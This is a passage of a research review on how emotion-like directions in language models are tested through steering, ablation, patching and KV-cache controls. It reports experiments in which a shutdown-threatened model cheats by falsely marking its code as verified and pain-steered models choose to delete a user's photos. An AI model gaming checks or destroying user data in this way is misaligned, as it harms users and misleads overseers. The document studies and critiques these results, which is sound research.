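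These results match the theory well, but they come from steering rather than removal. They show that appraisal directions can change how the model labels an emotion, but not that the model relies on appraisals when nobody intervenes. Tak and colleagues acknowledge that appraisals and emotion labels might only be correlated. A test would be to ablate the agency directions on texts the model labels "guilt" and check whether its answers shift towards "sadness", which doesn't depend on blaming oneself.

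Many of the texts in that study contain emotion words, so *Whether, Not Which* repeated its patching and knockout experiments with 96 vignettes that have none. One describes a table set for two with an untouched plate and an urn. In three models, patching succeeded 75% to 87.5% of the time when the source and target texts both contained emotion words, and 45% to 62.5% of the time when both were vignettes. Guessing among the eight emotions would succeed 12.5% of the time.

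The study then patched activations from texts with emotion words into runs on the vignettes. In all three models, this succeeded for 87.5% of pairs with the same emotion and 100% of pairs with different emotions. The paper concludes that the patch carries a general signal that something emotional is happening, which helps the model identify the vignette's emotion.

This conclusion doesn't fit the paper's definition of success, a shift in the model's answer towards the emotion of the source text. If activations from a text about rage shift the answer towards "rage" on a vignette about grief, the patch has carried something specific to rage. On the general-signal account, the answer would shift towards "grief". The difference between the two success rates is also very weak evidence, because there were only 8 pairs with the same emotion and 17 with different ones. In each model, the 87.5% rate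 means that one of the 8 same-emotion pairs failed. If the failure were equally likely to be any of the 25 pairs, it would fall among those 8 almost a third of the time.

The knockouts gave clearer results. In the instruction-trained version of Llama 3.2 1B, knocking out attention in layer 9 reduced accuracy by 52.5% on texts with emotion words and by 91.7% on the vignettes. The model evidently depends on this layer more when it has to infer the emotion from the situation. Knocking out attention reduced accuracy by more than 20% at only one layer for the texts with emotion words, but at 12 or 13 of the 16 layers for the vignettes (the paper gives both figures).

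Shu, Singh and ElSherief (2026), in *From Syntax to Emotion*, looked for smaller units, the features of sparse autoencoders. They gave three open models a text followed by the words "the emotion implied is:". They then set one feature at a time to zero in the later layers and measured how the score of the correct emotion word changed. Zeroing a feature removes only the activity already present, so this method comes closer than negative steering to testing the state that arose by itself.

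They kept the 5% of features with the largest effects, then traced which earlier features influenced those. This left 105 features in Gemma-2-2B, 256 in Gemma-2-9B and 92 in Llama-3.1-8B. The sizes of the effects are more informative than these totals, which partly reflect the cutoff, because the top 5% always includes some features even if their effects are small. In Gemma-2-2B, only two features specific to disgust changed any emotion's score by more than 0.4, and their descriptions concerned negative sentiment and emotional turmoil more than disgust. The model was also poor at recognising disgust.

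Shu and colleagues then trained a set of multipliers for the features they had chosen for their effects, and compared this with adjusting the most active features. Both methods improved recognition, but the first gave higher average scores in all three models, by about four or five points on a 100-point scale in the Gemma models and only one in Llama. A feature's activity is therefore some evidence of whether the model uses it, but intervening on the feature gives better evidence.

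In *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?*, Xing, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested emotion recognition from faces in models that accept both images and text. They computed directions for six basic emotions in each model. To check whether the models use these directions without steering, they removed from the activations the whole space that the directions span.

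Xing and colleagues report that removing the emotion space harmed emotion recognition substantially more than removing a random space with the same number of dimensions. This is better evidence than their steering results that the model ordinarily uses the emotional state, because ablation removes only information that came from the image.

But a random space is a weak control. On average, *k* random directions in a space of *d* dimensions contain *k*/*d* of a vector's squared length. Five random directions in 4,096 dimensions contain about 0.1%, so removing them barely changes the activations. Emotion directions are derived from the activations, so they will usually contain more. Some of the extra damage from removing them could come simply from making a larger change.

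*Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (2026) removes a seven-dimensional emotion space from Qwen language models, scaling the removal for each example so that the size of the change matches a target. It then measures how much more accuracy the models lose when the emotion space is removed than when a random space is removed. According to the paper, two changes of the same size can still differ in how much they disrupt later processing.

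All five studies are about identifying an emotion or sentiment. They give good evidence that models use emotional information when the answer depends on it, but they don't test whether it influences other tasks, such as coding.

### Producing an emotional tone

*Do LLMs "Feel"?* tests how a model expresses emotion. The researchers told Llama 3.2-3B to reply to everyday events in one of six emotions, such as anger, and computed emotion directions from the activations. They then looked for the parts of the model that write these directions into the residual stream. For each neuron in the small networks, they calculated how much its output pushed the stream towards the emotion. For each attention head, one of the parallel units in an attention step, they set its output to zero and measured how far the emotion reading fell.

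On new events, they switched off the highest-ranked neurons in every layer, from 2 to 128 at a time. The emotion reading dropped sharply after the first two to four neurons per layer, and removing more made little difference. Switching off a few attention heads had a similar effect, while switching off random neurons or heads had almost none. So a small number of components are responsible for much of the emotion reading.

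The ablations don't establish the paper's claim that these components are necessary for emotional expression. The researchers measured how the ablations changed the emotion reading, not the text the model wrote, and they had chosen the components for their contribution to that reading. Even with a lower reading, the model might produce an angry reply through a different mechanism. One could test this by telling the model to reply angrily, switching the components off, and counting how many replies still sound angry.

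The study's best-known figure comes from the opposite intervention. The researchers assembled the components into a "circuit" for each emotion, removed the instruction to be emotional, and added the average activity that went with the emotion. The language model GPT-4o-mini judged that 99.65% of the replies matched the intended emotion in style, compared with 91.22% for ordinary steering and 98.96% for telling the studied model which emotion to use.

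That is impressive control over tone, which the lay summary of *Do LLMs "Feel"?* for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML describes as control of emotional expression. The 99.65% figure is not the share of emotion in ordinary replies that the circuit accounts for. The judge assessed only the style of short replies, not decisions.

### Backup pathways

Removing a state can have no effect even when the model normally uses it. In the two-coordinate toy model, the activation is *h* = (*e*, *e*) and the output is *y* = 2*h*₂. If a later layer uses *h*₁ as a backup whenever *h*₂ is zero, ablating *h*₂ leaves the output at 2*e*. A researcher might then conclude that *h*₂ plays no role, though it produces the whole output in every ordinary run.

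Here, patching can reveal an effect that ablation misses. Replacing the second coordinate of a calm run's activation, *h* = (1, 1), with its value from a desperate run gives (1, −1). The second coordinate is not zero, so the backup stays off and the output changes from 2 to −2.

Real networks may have backups of this kind. In *Whether, Not Which*, the models with 8 or 9 billion parameters had at most one critical attention layer, even on the vignettes, where the 1-billion-parameter models had between 7 and 13. The paper attributes this to larger models spreading the processing over redundant pathways. Tak and colleagues similarly had to patch several layers at once to change larger models' answers. *Do LLMs "Feel"?* cites an earlier study in which Lee and colleagues identified "emotion neurons" and found that masking them produced inconsistent or trivial changes.

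None of these results proves that a backup took over. Each layer of a large network might contribute a little, with no mechanism that reacts to damage, or the masked neurons might have been active without affecting the behaviour. Removing several suspected copies together gives stronger evidence. If removing either of two copies does nothing but removing both changes the behaviour, at least one of them must be able to carry the effect.

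If researchers remove the "desperate" direction from the last token at one layer, later layers can still use attention to retrieve emotional information from the keys and values of earlier tokens. Ablating the direction at every token and layer removes more of this information. It also disturbs the network more, which makes it harder to tell whether a change in behaviour comes from the missing emotion or from general damage.

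### Effects that the intervention creates

Removal can also produce an effect that the state doesn't have. In the three-coordinate toy model, coding sessions give *h* = (*e*, *e*, 0) and *y* = 2*h*₂ + 5*h*₃, and the direction built from stories is (1, 1, 1). Its unit vector is *v* = (1, 1, 1)/√3. The reading is *h* · *v* = 2*e*/√3, so ablation subtracts (2*e*/3, 2*e*/3, 2*e*/3) and leaves

*h*′ = (*e*/3, *e*/3, −2*e*/3).

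The third coordinate was zero before the ablation and is now −2*e*/3. The output becomes 2(*e*/3) + 5(−2*e*/3) = −8*e*/3.

| Intervention | Activation *h* | Output *y* | Calm (*e* = 1) | Desperate (*e* = −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (*e*, *e*, 0) | 2*e* | 2 | −2 |
| Set the second coordinate to zero | (*e*, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ablate (1, 1, 1) | (*e*/3, *e*/3, −2*e*/3) | −8*e*/3 | −2.67 | 2.67 |

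After ablation, the reading along (1, 1, 1) is exactly zero, as it should be, but the output depends on the emotion more strongly than before and in the opposite direction. Ablation makes the three coordinates sum to zero, so a coordinate that was already zero becomes negative to balance what remains in the other two. If the weight on the second coordinate were 0 instead of 2, the emotion would not affect ordinary sessions, yet ablation would change the output from 0 to −10*e*/3.

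Researchers can detect this failure by ablating the direction on both calm and desperate prompts. If ablation has removed the emotion's influence, the difference between the two outputs should shrink. In the example it grows from 4 to 5.33. A researcher who ran only the desperate prompt would see the output rise from −2 to 2.67 and might think removing the desperation had made the model calm.

Patching part of a vector can go wrong in a similar way. Suppose researchers choose the direction (1, 0, 1), which combines the first coordinate, which the output ignores, with the third, which is silent in coding sessions. Neither affects the output in an ordinary session. The calm activation is (1, 1, 0) and the desperate one is (−1, −1, 0), so their readings along this direction differ. Moving the calm reading into the desperate run gives

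(−1, −1, 0) + (1, 0, 1) = (0, −1, 1),

and the output changes from −2 to 3. The difference in readings comes entirely from the idle first coordinate, but the patch passes half of the change to the silent third coordinate, which has a large weight. Patching the whole vector would avoid this, since it would give (1, 1, 0) and the ordinary calm output of 2.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda described this problem in 2023 and called it an interpretability illusion. They argued that patching a subspace can make a model behave as though a feature had changed, even though the effect comes from a dormant pathway. They gave examples from tasks such as working out which person in a sentence receives something. Wu, Geiger and colleagues replied in 2024 that the definition was too broad because it also counted some intuitively correct explanations as illusions. They attributed the illusions found in practice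 to the way Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their directions.

The disagreement is partly about what counts as the right variable. Networks spread concepts over many neurons, so a useful direction will often include components that look idle when examined separately. The arithmetic of the toy example holds either way. Emotion researchers can check for the problem by splitting the patched direction into the part that later layers respond to and the part they don't, then patching each separately. If neither part has an effect alone but the two together do, the patch is probably using a dormant pathway.

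### Directions that steer but fail on removal

Two small forum experiments suggest that these problems occur in practice. An independent researcher tested directions for refusal and sycophancy in open models from four families. Projecting out a direction that could detect and steer a behaviour sometimes failed to reduce that behaviour. In Gemma-2, removing a difference-of-means direction for refusal failed, but removing one taken from a fitted classifier worked. For sycophancy in Llama-3, removing the difference-of-means direction worked and removing the classifier direction failed.

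The researcher's explanation is that a difference of means can pick up a property that only correlates with the behaviour, such as formality or sentence length. Removing the direction may mainly delete that property and leave what produces the behaviour largely intact. Emotion directions also come from differences of means, so they could have the same weakness. Sofroniew and colleagues removed the main components of neutral dialogue from their emotion directions, but this wouldn't remove a property that varies mainly among emotional stories.

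The second experiment, *Emotion steering moves cheat*, comes closer to the coding case. Gemma-2-2B, a small open model, was told that it had failed a coding test seven times and faced a shutdown if it failed again. The model could cheat by changing a setting to falsely mark its solution as verified. It did so in 26% of unsteered runs, 44% when steered towards "calm" and "confident" together, and 4% when steered away from them. In another version of the task, where it could copy a stored answer, steering in either direction reduced cheating.

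The author then trained probes on the model's replies and subtracted the resulting directions, including one that predicted cheating, at every token as the model wrote. In five of six comparisons, the rate of cheating changed by no more than 10 points. The author contrasts this with adding a direction, which did change behaviour. But the added and subtracted directions came from different sources, so the difference in results could equally be due to the quality of the directions. Separate probes, which predicted cheating from the model's activations before it began to reply, did well within each condition (an AUC of 0.80 to 0.90) but were near chance on conditions left out of their training. The subtracted directions were not tested on held-out conditions. If they were also specific to particular conditions, we wouldn't expect subtracting them to stop the model cheating.

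In a third result from the post, either removing or adding a single sparse feature associated with cheating raised the cheating rate by about 25 points. If the feature promoted cheating, removing it should have lowered the rate, so the author concludes that both interventions disrupted the model's deliberation.

This is weak evidence. Each condition in the subtraction test had only 30 to 50 runs, so the test could have missed a 20-point effect in one of them, and the two language models that judged the replies agreed only moderately about what counted as cheating. LessWrong, a forum, also rejected the post under its rule against work written with language models. The author also did not remove the emotion direction itself. A direct experiment on the original coding case would ablate the "desperate" direction in unsteered sessions, where the failed tests had raised its reading. It would then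 compare the cheating rate with the rate after an equally disruptive ablation of something else.

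## Holding the words fixed so that only the internal state differs

Steering a model or ablating part of its state usually changes the text it writes, which then becomes part of its input. Those words may be enough to change what the model does next, as with the coding assistant's remark about using a formula. In a text-only control, researchers measure how much the words explain by running the model on exactly the same text without the intervention and checking how much of the change in behaviour remains.

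The two runs can differ because of the KV cache. If researchers add a vector to a token's activations at one layer, the later layers compute different keys and values for that token. These stay in the cache after the steering stops, and later tokens can attend to them. *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025) describes a way to control a model through the cache alone, by editing the stored keys and values once after the model has read the prompt. Rerunning the words without steering replaces the altered cache with the one the words would ordinarily produce.

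*Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (Berg and Kaiser, 2026) used this control to test whether a pleasant or unpleasant state can affect a choice the model makes after the steering has stopped.

### A choice between two zones

To get a valence direction, they had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 56 short first-person passages for each of four pleasant states, such as relief, and four unpleasant ones, such as dread. They then used a method close to Anthropic's: they took the difference between the pleasant and unpleasant averages and removed the ten largest principal components of neutral passages.

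They added this direction at the middle layer of each model. A dose of 1 is the largest amount that passed their tests for coherent text and a shift in tone, and a dose of −1 subtracts the same amount. In OLMo-2-32B, the open model they studied most closely, a dose of 1 added a vector 30% as long as a typical activation.

Each session has two zones with meaningless names, such as Zone K7 and Zone M2. The model visits each zone six times. On each visit, the prompt tells the model it is now in that zone and asks for a few sentences about its experience there. The researchers pick one zone at random and steer the model only during visits to that zone. They then switch the steering off and ask the model which zone it would like to continue in.

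In one session at a dose of −1, OLMo described the steered zone as silent and oppressive, with flickering lights and a sense of being watched. It described the other zone as having street music and the smell of food, and chose to continue there. Someone who had read only the descriptions would probably have made the same choice, so this session alone doesn't show that the model used anything except the words.

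Berg and Kaiser measure the model's preference with a choice margin:

*m* = log *p*(steered zone) − log *p*(other zone).

Here *p* is the probability the model gives to a zone's name as its answer, and the logarithm is natural. A margin of 0 means both names are equally likely, and a margin of 1 means the steered zone's name is about 2.7 times as likely as the other.

The margin is computed twice, once with the original cache, which was produced under steering, and once with a cache rebuilt from the same words without steering. The margin with the rebuilt cache measures the effect of the words alone, called the text channel. Subtracting it from the original margin gives the hidden-state channel, which is the additional effect of the steered cache.

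This comparison holds the words fixed, but the model wrote them under steering. It might, for example, favour a zone when the tone of the text matches the stored activations. In a stricter version, which Berg and Kaiser call the fixed-text design, the model writes all twelve descriptions without steering. The researchers then run the finished transcript through the model again, steering only on the turns for one zone. The words are therefore the same at every dose and don't reflect the steering.

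The following margins are invented, for one session with a positive dose and the same zone names throughout.

| Text written | Cache built | Choice margin |
|---|---|---|
| Without steering | Without steering | 0.3 |
| Without steering | With steering | 1.1 |
| With steering | Without steering | 1.3 |
| With steering | With steering | 2.1 |

The more cheerful words raise the margin by 1.3 − 0.3 = 1.0. In this example, the hidden state adds 0.8 with either text (2.1 − 1.3 with the cheerful words and 1.1 − 0.3 with the unsteered words). An increase of 0.8 multiplies the odds of choosing the steered zone by about 2.2. If the two names were the only options, the probability of choosing that zone would rise from 57% to 75% in the fixed-text version.

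Steering did not cause the starting margin of 0.3. The model may prefer one name, or the unsteered description of one zone may be more appealing. These preferences average out over many sessions because the researchers choose the steered zone at random. Subtracting one margin from the other within each session also removes them, which makes the estimate more precise.

### How the hidden state affected the choice

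In OLMo, the margin rose with the dose through both channels. Berg and Kaiser ran 300 sessions with text written under steering and 160 with fixed text, and the hidden-state effect was about the same size in both. When they compared the two designs directly across seven open models, the estimates differed detectably in only three, by 11% to 16% of the effect.

In one complete fixed-text session in the paper's appendix, the margin without steering was 1.78, or odds of about 6 to 1 in favour of the zone chosen for steering. With a full positive dose during cache construction, the margin was 3.53, or about 34 to 1. The model named the same zone both times because the unsteered text had already given it a crackling fireplace and freshly brewed tea, while describing the other as something like a sterile laboratory. Counting the model's choices would therefore have missed the change. The effect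 may have been larger or smaller in other sessions.

The hidden state could also outweigh the words. After the model had written pleasant descriptions under positive steering, Berg and Kaiser rebuilt the cache with negative steering. This could reverse the model's preference, even though the steered zone still had the more pleasant descriptions.

A less interesting explanation is that steering makes a zone's name easier to retrieve, so the model tends to give that name whatever the question. Berg and Kaiser tested this by asking which zone the model would rather avoid. The effect reversed in every model that had shown one with the original question. Suppose steering makes the zone more attractive by *v* and makes its name generally more likely by *b*. The margin then changes by *v* + *b* when the model chooses where to continue and by −*v* + *b* when it chooses what to avoid. Half the difference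 is

((*v* + *b*) − (−*v* + *b*))/2 = *v*,

which no longer contains the general tendency to name the zone.

In all seven models, the valence direction had a larger effect on this combined measure than any of 24 random directions of the same length. By chance, it would rank first in a given model 1 time in 25. But the evidence is weaker for two of the models. In Qwen3-32B, the effect came entirely from the question about avoiding a zone. In Gemma-3-27B, it shrank at the largest doses, and the model tended to turn against any steered zone. Berg and Kaiser report a robust hidden-state effect in the other five: OLMo-2-32B, Qwen2.5-32B, Qwen3-14B, Mistral-Small-24B and Llama-3.1-8B.

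Since later layers may barely respond to random directions, Berg and Kaiser also built three meaningful directions from texts contrasting indoor with outdoor, large with small, and fast with slow. In separate tests, these directions mostly changed the model's answers as intended. For instance, steering OLMo towards "large" made it more likely to describe its surroundings as large. In the five models with a robust valence effect, these directions changed the choice of zone less than valence did. This is good evidence that the effect requires more than a meaningful direction.

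The comparison with directions for size and speed doesn't show that the valence direction has to represent a feeling. Size and speed give little reason to prefer a zone, whereas almost any sense of "good" would. A stricter comparison would use a direction for quality that doesn't involve emotions, such as one built from descriptions of reliable and faulty machines. If that direction moved the choice just as much, "evaluation" would be a better name than "valence" for what the model used.

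Steering might also have garbled the descriptions, as it seems to have done when Sofroniew and colleagues made their model call fraud heartwarming. To check this, Berg and Kaiser asked the models to repeat a description word for word. Accuracy stayed about the same across doses in five models but fell at larger doses in Gemma and Mistral, so most of the models could still retrieve the words. The check is incomplete, though, because a model can copy a sentence accurately while processing its meaning differently.

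The effect persisted in another test without descriptions, where each visit consisted only of a statement that the model was in a zone, followed by an empty reply. With positive steering, all seven models favoured the steered zone, and the valence direction beat every random direction in all of them except Gemma. Emotional word associations can't easily explain this, because the zone names are meaningless and steering is off when the model answers.

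In three models, including OLMo, Berg and Kaiser could still detect the effect at one thirty-second of the full dose. In OLMo, the vector at that dose is less than 1% as long as a typical activation, so the effect probably doesn't depend on pushing the activations far outside their normal range. But a pathway that is inactive in ordinary runs could still respond to a small push, as the third coordinate does in the toy model.

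The researchers also mixed keys from a steered cache with values from an unsteered one, and the reverse. In Llama, the changed keys accounted for most of the effect. In Qwen3-14B, the changed values did, and in OLMo, both contributed. Models can evidently show the same preference even when the steering affects attention in different ways.

### A direction that training put to use

Berg and Kaiser repeated the experiment on four versions of OLMo from successive stages of training. The base model has learned only to predict text. Supervised fine-tuning then trains it on example conversations. Next, direct preference optimisation trains it on pairs of replies, making the preferred reply more likely relative to the other. Reinforcement learning then produces the final model. Every version processed the same transcripts, which the final model had written while being steered.

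The hidden state had almost no effect on the base model's choice and only a small effect after supervised fine-tuning. Most of the effect appeared during preference optimisation. The valence direction hardly changed, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.995 between any two versions, so the base model already had nearly the same direction but barely used it for this choice. Comparing only the directions would not have revealed this difference in behaviour between versions.

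Berg and Kaiser suggest that preference optimisation teaches the model to associate positive representations with preferred outputs. Alternatively, it may teach the model to answer questions about its preferences from the conversation. The text channel was also small in the base model, which hardly responded even when the words plainly favoured one zone. One could separate these explanations by checking whether the base model can choose a zone on ordinary factual grounds, such as which one has a library.

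The pattern may also be specific to this task. When Sofroniew and colleagues steered on descriptions of activities, the base version of Claude showed much the same relationship between emotion and preference as the final version. Those activities had meanings the base model had already learned from its training text, whereas the zone experiment requires a model to attach a value to a meaningless name.

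### Whose visit it is

A person who was miserable somewhere may avoid the place because they remember how they felt. To test whether the model's choice depends on the state being its own, Berg and Kaiser rewrote the fixed transcripts so that a person called Maya visits the zones. They steered the model on the descriptions of her visits and asked it which zone it would choose for itself.

In OLMo, steering on Maya's visits had 1.08 times the effect of steering on the model's own visits. The ratio was 1.01 in Qwen2.5-32B and 0.99 in Llama. Other wordings of the question gave ratios from 0.64 to 1.22, and no model consistently showed a larger effect for its own visits.

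When the model and Maya both visited the zones in one conversation, the model's own visits mattered somewhat more for its own choice. Steering on Maya's visits had 79% to 91% as much effect on that choice as steering on the model's own visits, depending on the model and the question. When the model predicted Maya's choice, her visits mattered more. The researchers also asked about Sam, who had never been to either zone and so had no experience on which to base a preference. Steering changed the prediction for Sam at least as much as it changed the model's own choice.

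Berg and Kaiser conclude that the state mainly becomes a value attached to the zone, which can inform a choice no matter who is choosing. The results fit this reading well, since a model that has come to treat Zone K7 as a good place would choose it, recommend it and expect Sam to like it. This still counts as computational use, because the hidden state changed the later choice. But it gives little support to the idea that the model was acting on a memory of its own good or bad mood.

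### Removing a negative state

In a separate experiment, OLMo could control the steering itself. The prompt described the session as technical configuration and didn't say what the "adjustment" to the model's processing would do. After two steered turns, the model could use one tool to apply the adjustment to its next response and another to clear it. From the second of eight rounds onward, the researchers applied the steering by default.

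The model called the clearing tool on about 35% of turns with active steering at a dose of −1, about 21% at −0.5, and 4% to 5% at positive doses. With random directions, it called the tool on about 7%, so a general tendency to undo any intervention can't explain the result.

The model did not choose positive steering to the same extent. The tool let it set the strength, up to the dose used in the earlier turns. After turns with a full positive dose, the model applied the adjustment on the first offer in 13.5% of conversations, compared with 10% after turns without steering. With 200 conversations in each condition, chance could easily produce that difference. The 13.5% rate was also higher than the 6.5% for random directions, but random steering may have made the model less likely to use any tool.

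Berg and Kaiser's experiment did not hold the words fixed, so it does not establish their interpretation that the model removed the steering to escape an unpleasant state. Negative steering can change what the model writes about how the session is going, and the model may remove the steering because its own replies suggest a problem. Steering was also active when the model wrote the tool call, so it could have directly made words such as "reset" more likely. Researchers could test this by giving the tools neutral names and swapping their functions in half the conversations. If the model still learned to use whichever tool removed the negative state, it would be harder to attribute the result to the tool's name.

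The model sometimes cleared the steering and denied having personal experiences in the same reply. Similarly, *All Quiet on the Neural Front* found that models rarely name an injected pain state when asked about themselves, so a test based only on their answers could miss an effect on their actions.

### Injected states and ordinary ones

The fixed-text design shows that a hidden state can change a choice when the words stay the same. It doesn't show that states arising without steering do so, because researchers created the difference between the two caches and chose its direction, its strength and the tokens it applied to.

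Running the text-only control on an ordinary session can't show whether the model used an emotional state. If nobody has intervened, processing the transcript again produces the same keys and values, apart from small numerical differences. The hidden-state effect as Berg and Kaiser define it would then be zero, even if the model relied heavily on an emotional state that the words had produced. Their channels separate the effects of an intervention, so they don't divide ordinary behaviour into parts caused by words and by emotion.

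Researchers can study a naturally arising state by varying the text before a passage and then removing that earlier text from the cache. For example, a model could read the same description of a zone after good news in one run and bad news in another. The researchers would delete the keys and values for the news, keep those for the description, and ask for a choice. Any difference between the choices would have to come from what the model had carried over from the news into its processing of the description. Sofroniew and colleagues have already found such carryover in identical text about an anniversary party, which gives different "happy" readings depending on what the user said earlier about the marriage. The carryover would also include other information from the news, so researchers could patch only the part along an emotion direction to narrow down the cause.

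Berg and Kaiser tested only choices between meaningless names, which may be unusually easy to influence because the model has little else to go on. The same method would work on the coding task. Researchers could take an unsteered transcript up to the point where the tests have failed, rebuild its cache with and without "desperate" steering, and let the model continue without further steering. If cheating were more common with the steered cache, the words before that point could not explain the difference. Researchers would still need to examine the new text, since the hidden state might change the model's next sentence, which then leads to the shortcut.

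### Traces that outlast the steering

Berg and Kaiser summarise *Persistence and introspection of emotion features* (Sauers, Imago, Janus and Tessera, 2026) as showing that brief steering can leave emotion-related traces in the activations that remain detectable hundreds of tokens later.

A trace could last that long through either channel. Steering may make the model write a gloomy sentence, and the activations at later tokens may then reflect that sentence. Or the altered keys and values may carry the emotion forward even though the words show no sign of it. Rerunning the same text without steering and measuring the trace again would separate the two. This comparison is necessary because text alone can affect readings long afterward. Zhang and Zhong could decode the emotion of a user's message far into a model's reply without steering.

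Berg and Kaiser cite the persistent traces as evidence that representations of emotion are causally active, but detecting a trace doesn't support that by itself, however long the trace lasts. Their experiment provides the missing evidence for valence by measuring a choice after the steering has ended and comparing it with a choice based on the same words.

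## Comparing self-report, behaviour and internal state

Steering, ablation and rebuilding a cache all require access to a model's activations. Most people who use or oversee a model don't have that access, but they can ask the model how it feels. If its answers changed reliably with its internal state, asking could replace some of these experiments.

A model's answers about its emotions are evidence of an internal state only if they change by more than the words in the conversation can explain, because a model that has just written a gloomy paragraph can infer gloom by rereading it. Even then, the answers would not show that the state affected the code the model wrote or the email it sent. To compare report, state and action, researchers need a state they can put into a model, decode, ask about and connect to a choice. The most thoroughly tested example is a direction for pain.

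### A direction for pain

In *The Pain Axis*, Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026) use "pain" to cover grief, humiliation, repeated failure and being forced to act against one's values, as well as physical pain. They wrote 200 short texts ending in "I feel:". Half describe painful situations, and the other half describe threats, things that provoke anger or disgust, bad news about the world, bodily sensations that don't hurt, and neutral facts. The pain direction is the difference between the two halves' average activations at the final colon, cleaned up in much the same way as Claude's emotion directions. They computed it in 25 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters.

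Averaged word vectors can also separate most of these sentences, so the separation alone is weak evidence about the models. A better check used sentences that describe an injury but state that it doesn't hurt. In every model, these sentences had lower readings than the pain sentences but higher readings than the other controls, so the direction responds mainly to felt pain and slightly to injury.

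The pain direction's similarity to other unpleasant states depends on how the directions are calculated. Its cosine similarity is 0.12 with the fear direction and 0.21 with the direction for negative emotion. But fear and negative emotion are among the controls, so subtracting the controls removes much of what they share with pain. When Tagliabue and colleagues built every direction against neutral sentences instead, the similarities rose to 0.58 and 0.77.

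Adding the direction to neutral prompts, such as one about putting receipts in a drawer, produced distress in all 25 models. As the dose increased, the output went from vague discomfort to statements like "I am a failure", then to repetition or nonsense. The models rarely mentioned a body, so "worthlessness" might describe the direction's effect on text better than "pain". This matters when researchers ask a model to choose a label for its state.

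### Deleting the photographs

Tagliabue and colleagues tested the direction's effect on action in three sizes of Qwen2.5. They first fine-tuned each model on 1,684 examples to stop it from answering questions about its states with a stock denial. None of the examples mentioned pain or buttons. In the test, the model talked with a user and then had to press one of two buttons by naming it.

The design is based on studies in which animals in pain choose to take painkillers. One button "relieves your pain" but permanently deletes the user's poems and the photos of their children, while the other does nothing. The 32-billion-parameter model chose to delete the photos in 54.7% of trials when steered with pain, 15.3% when steered with random directions and 0% without steering.

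Further controls count against the apparent explanation that the model was harming the user's interests to get relief. When the researchers removed the promise of relief, the steered model chose to delete the photos more often, in 75% of trials. When relief had no downside, pain steering made the model less likely to choose it (56% of trials, compared with 86% without steering). The next table shows the 32-billion-parameter model's first choices when neither button came with a promise of relief.

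| Choice | No steering | Random | Fear | Sadness | Pain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the photos rather than do nothing | 0% | 13% | 3% | 59% | 75% |
| Delete the photos rather than turn on a lamp | 0% | 8% | 7% | 10% | 83% |
| Delete the photos rather than the user's spam | 0% | 19% | 16% | 61% | 94% |
| Delete its own weights rather than turn on a lamp | 1% | 15% | 15% | 36% | 88% |
| Send a false answer rather than an accurate one | 0% | 2% | 1% | 0% | 0% |

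General damage to the model can't easily explain these choices. The steered model answered factual questions as accurately as before, and no more than 5 of 100 further random directions matched the pain direction on any of four comparisons. The results with the lamp also differ between pain and sadness, while those with the switch that does nothing do not. The experiment is good evidence that the injected direction can change a decision.

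The direction's contribution to the decision is less clear. When the researchers asked which button would be better to press and which would be worse, the steered model named the harmful one both times on 52% of prompts. In Berg and Kaiser's zone experiment, by contrast, reversing the question reversed the effect, as one would expect of a preference. The effect of pain steering also depends on keeping the dose within a narrow range. At half the dose, most choices stayed close to normal, and at one and a half times the dose, the choice between deleting the photos and doing nothing depended heavily on which button came first.

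The direction has not shown the same effect when it becomes active without steering. Tagliabue and colleagues tested this with 140 conversations in which a user insults, dismisses or gaslights the model. These conversations raise the pain reading, but in 560 choices the model never pressed the button that deletes the photos. Removing the direction also left replies to hostile users essentially unchanged in 24 of 25 models, although the models had mostly agreed with the user or denied having feelings, so there was little distress to remove.

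### Whose pain it is

A developer removed the pain direction from another Qwen model and released the modified version. The developer argues that the direction only signals that a text is about pain, no matter who is suffering. If so, the presence of the direction would be no reason to expect a model to report being in pain.

Tagliabue and colleagues have evidence that the readings don't just track the topic of the conversation. They took readings just before the model's reply in 420 conversations and expressed them in standard deviations from each model's average. Hostility or pressure aimed at the model averaged +0.43, ordinary requests −0.35 and a user's own suffering −0.60. Readings were lowest when the user was in physical pain, such as from a broken arm, which is the opposite of what a topic signal would predict. The same calculation on static word vectors did not reproduce the gap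 between harm to the model and the user's suffering.

Insults and grief differ in more than their target, so the researchers also changed the target of the insults, for example from "You're an idiot" to "I'm an idiot". The readings fell by 0.39 to 0.51, about half of their rise above ordinary requests. Some of the gap between insults and grief therefore depends on whom the words are aimed at.

*All Quiet on the Neural Front*, by Emilio Ferrara of the University of Southern California, tested the topic account in three models with mixed results. First-person pain sentences moved the reading about twice as far as third-person versions, a larger difference than the pronouns alone could explain. Ferrara also quoted identical threats and insults, varying whether they were aimed at the assistant, a coworker or the user, and found that the target with the highest reading depended on the layer. In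 Qwen2.5-32B, harm to the assistant gave the highest reading in 15 of 64 layers, mostly early ones. In the late layers of all three models, harm to someone else gave higher readings.

The direction therefore carries some information about whose pain it is, but it doesn't single out the model. Tagliabue and colleagues still found the gap when they swapped the user and assistant roles, and when they told the model that it was Marie Curie or a talking teapot. The gap shrank to about a fifth of its size when two characters in a book exchanged the hostile lines. These results are consistent with a direction that tracks harm to whoever is about to speak, but the tests can't distinguish that from a representation of the model itself.

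### Asking the model what changed

Ferrara then asked whether models can report the pain state. The main experiment used Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, and the version of Qwen2.5-7B fine-tuned to remove its stock denials. Each model performed 120 neutral tasks while Ferrara added a direction for pain, sadness or fear at every token of the task and the answer. The four doses ranged from 0.3 to 1.5 times the length of a typical activation. The original button task used a dose of about 0.6.

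In a new turn, the model had to report whether anything had changed and choose among pain, sadness, fear, a non-emotional push, and nothing. One version of the question mentioned that researchers might have altered the model's activations, another asked about an injected pattern, and the third asked only how the model felt.

Ferrara compared the reports with three controls:

- In sham runs, the model did the same task with nothing added.
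- In random runs, Ferrara added random directions that disrupted the output as much as the pain direction did.
- In text-only runs, the model answered the question after reading the same transcript, including the altered answer, with the steering removed.

The random runs use the matching that was missing from the refusal experiments of Sun and colleagues. If *p* is the list of next-token probabilities without steering, *q* is the list with steering, and *m* is their average, the disruption is

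½ Σ *p* log(*p*/*m*) + ½ Σ *q* log(*q*/*m*).

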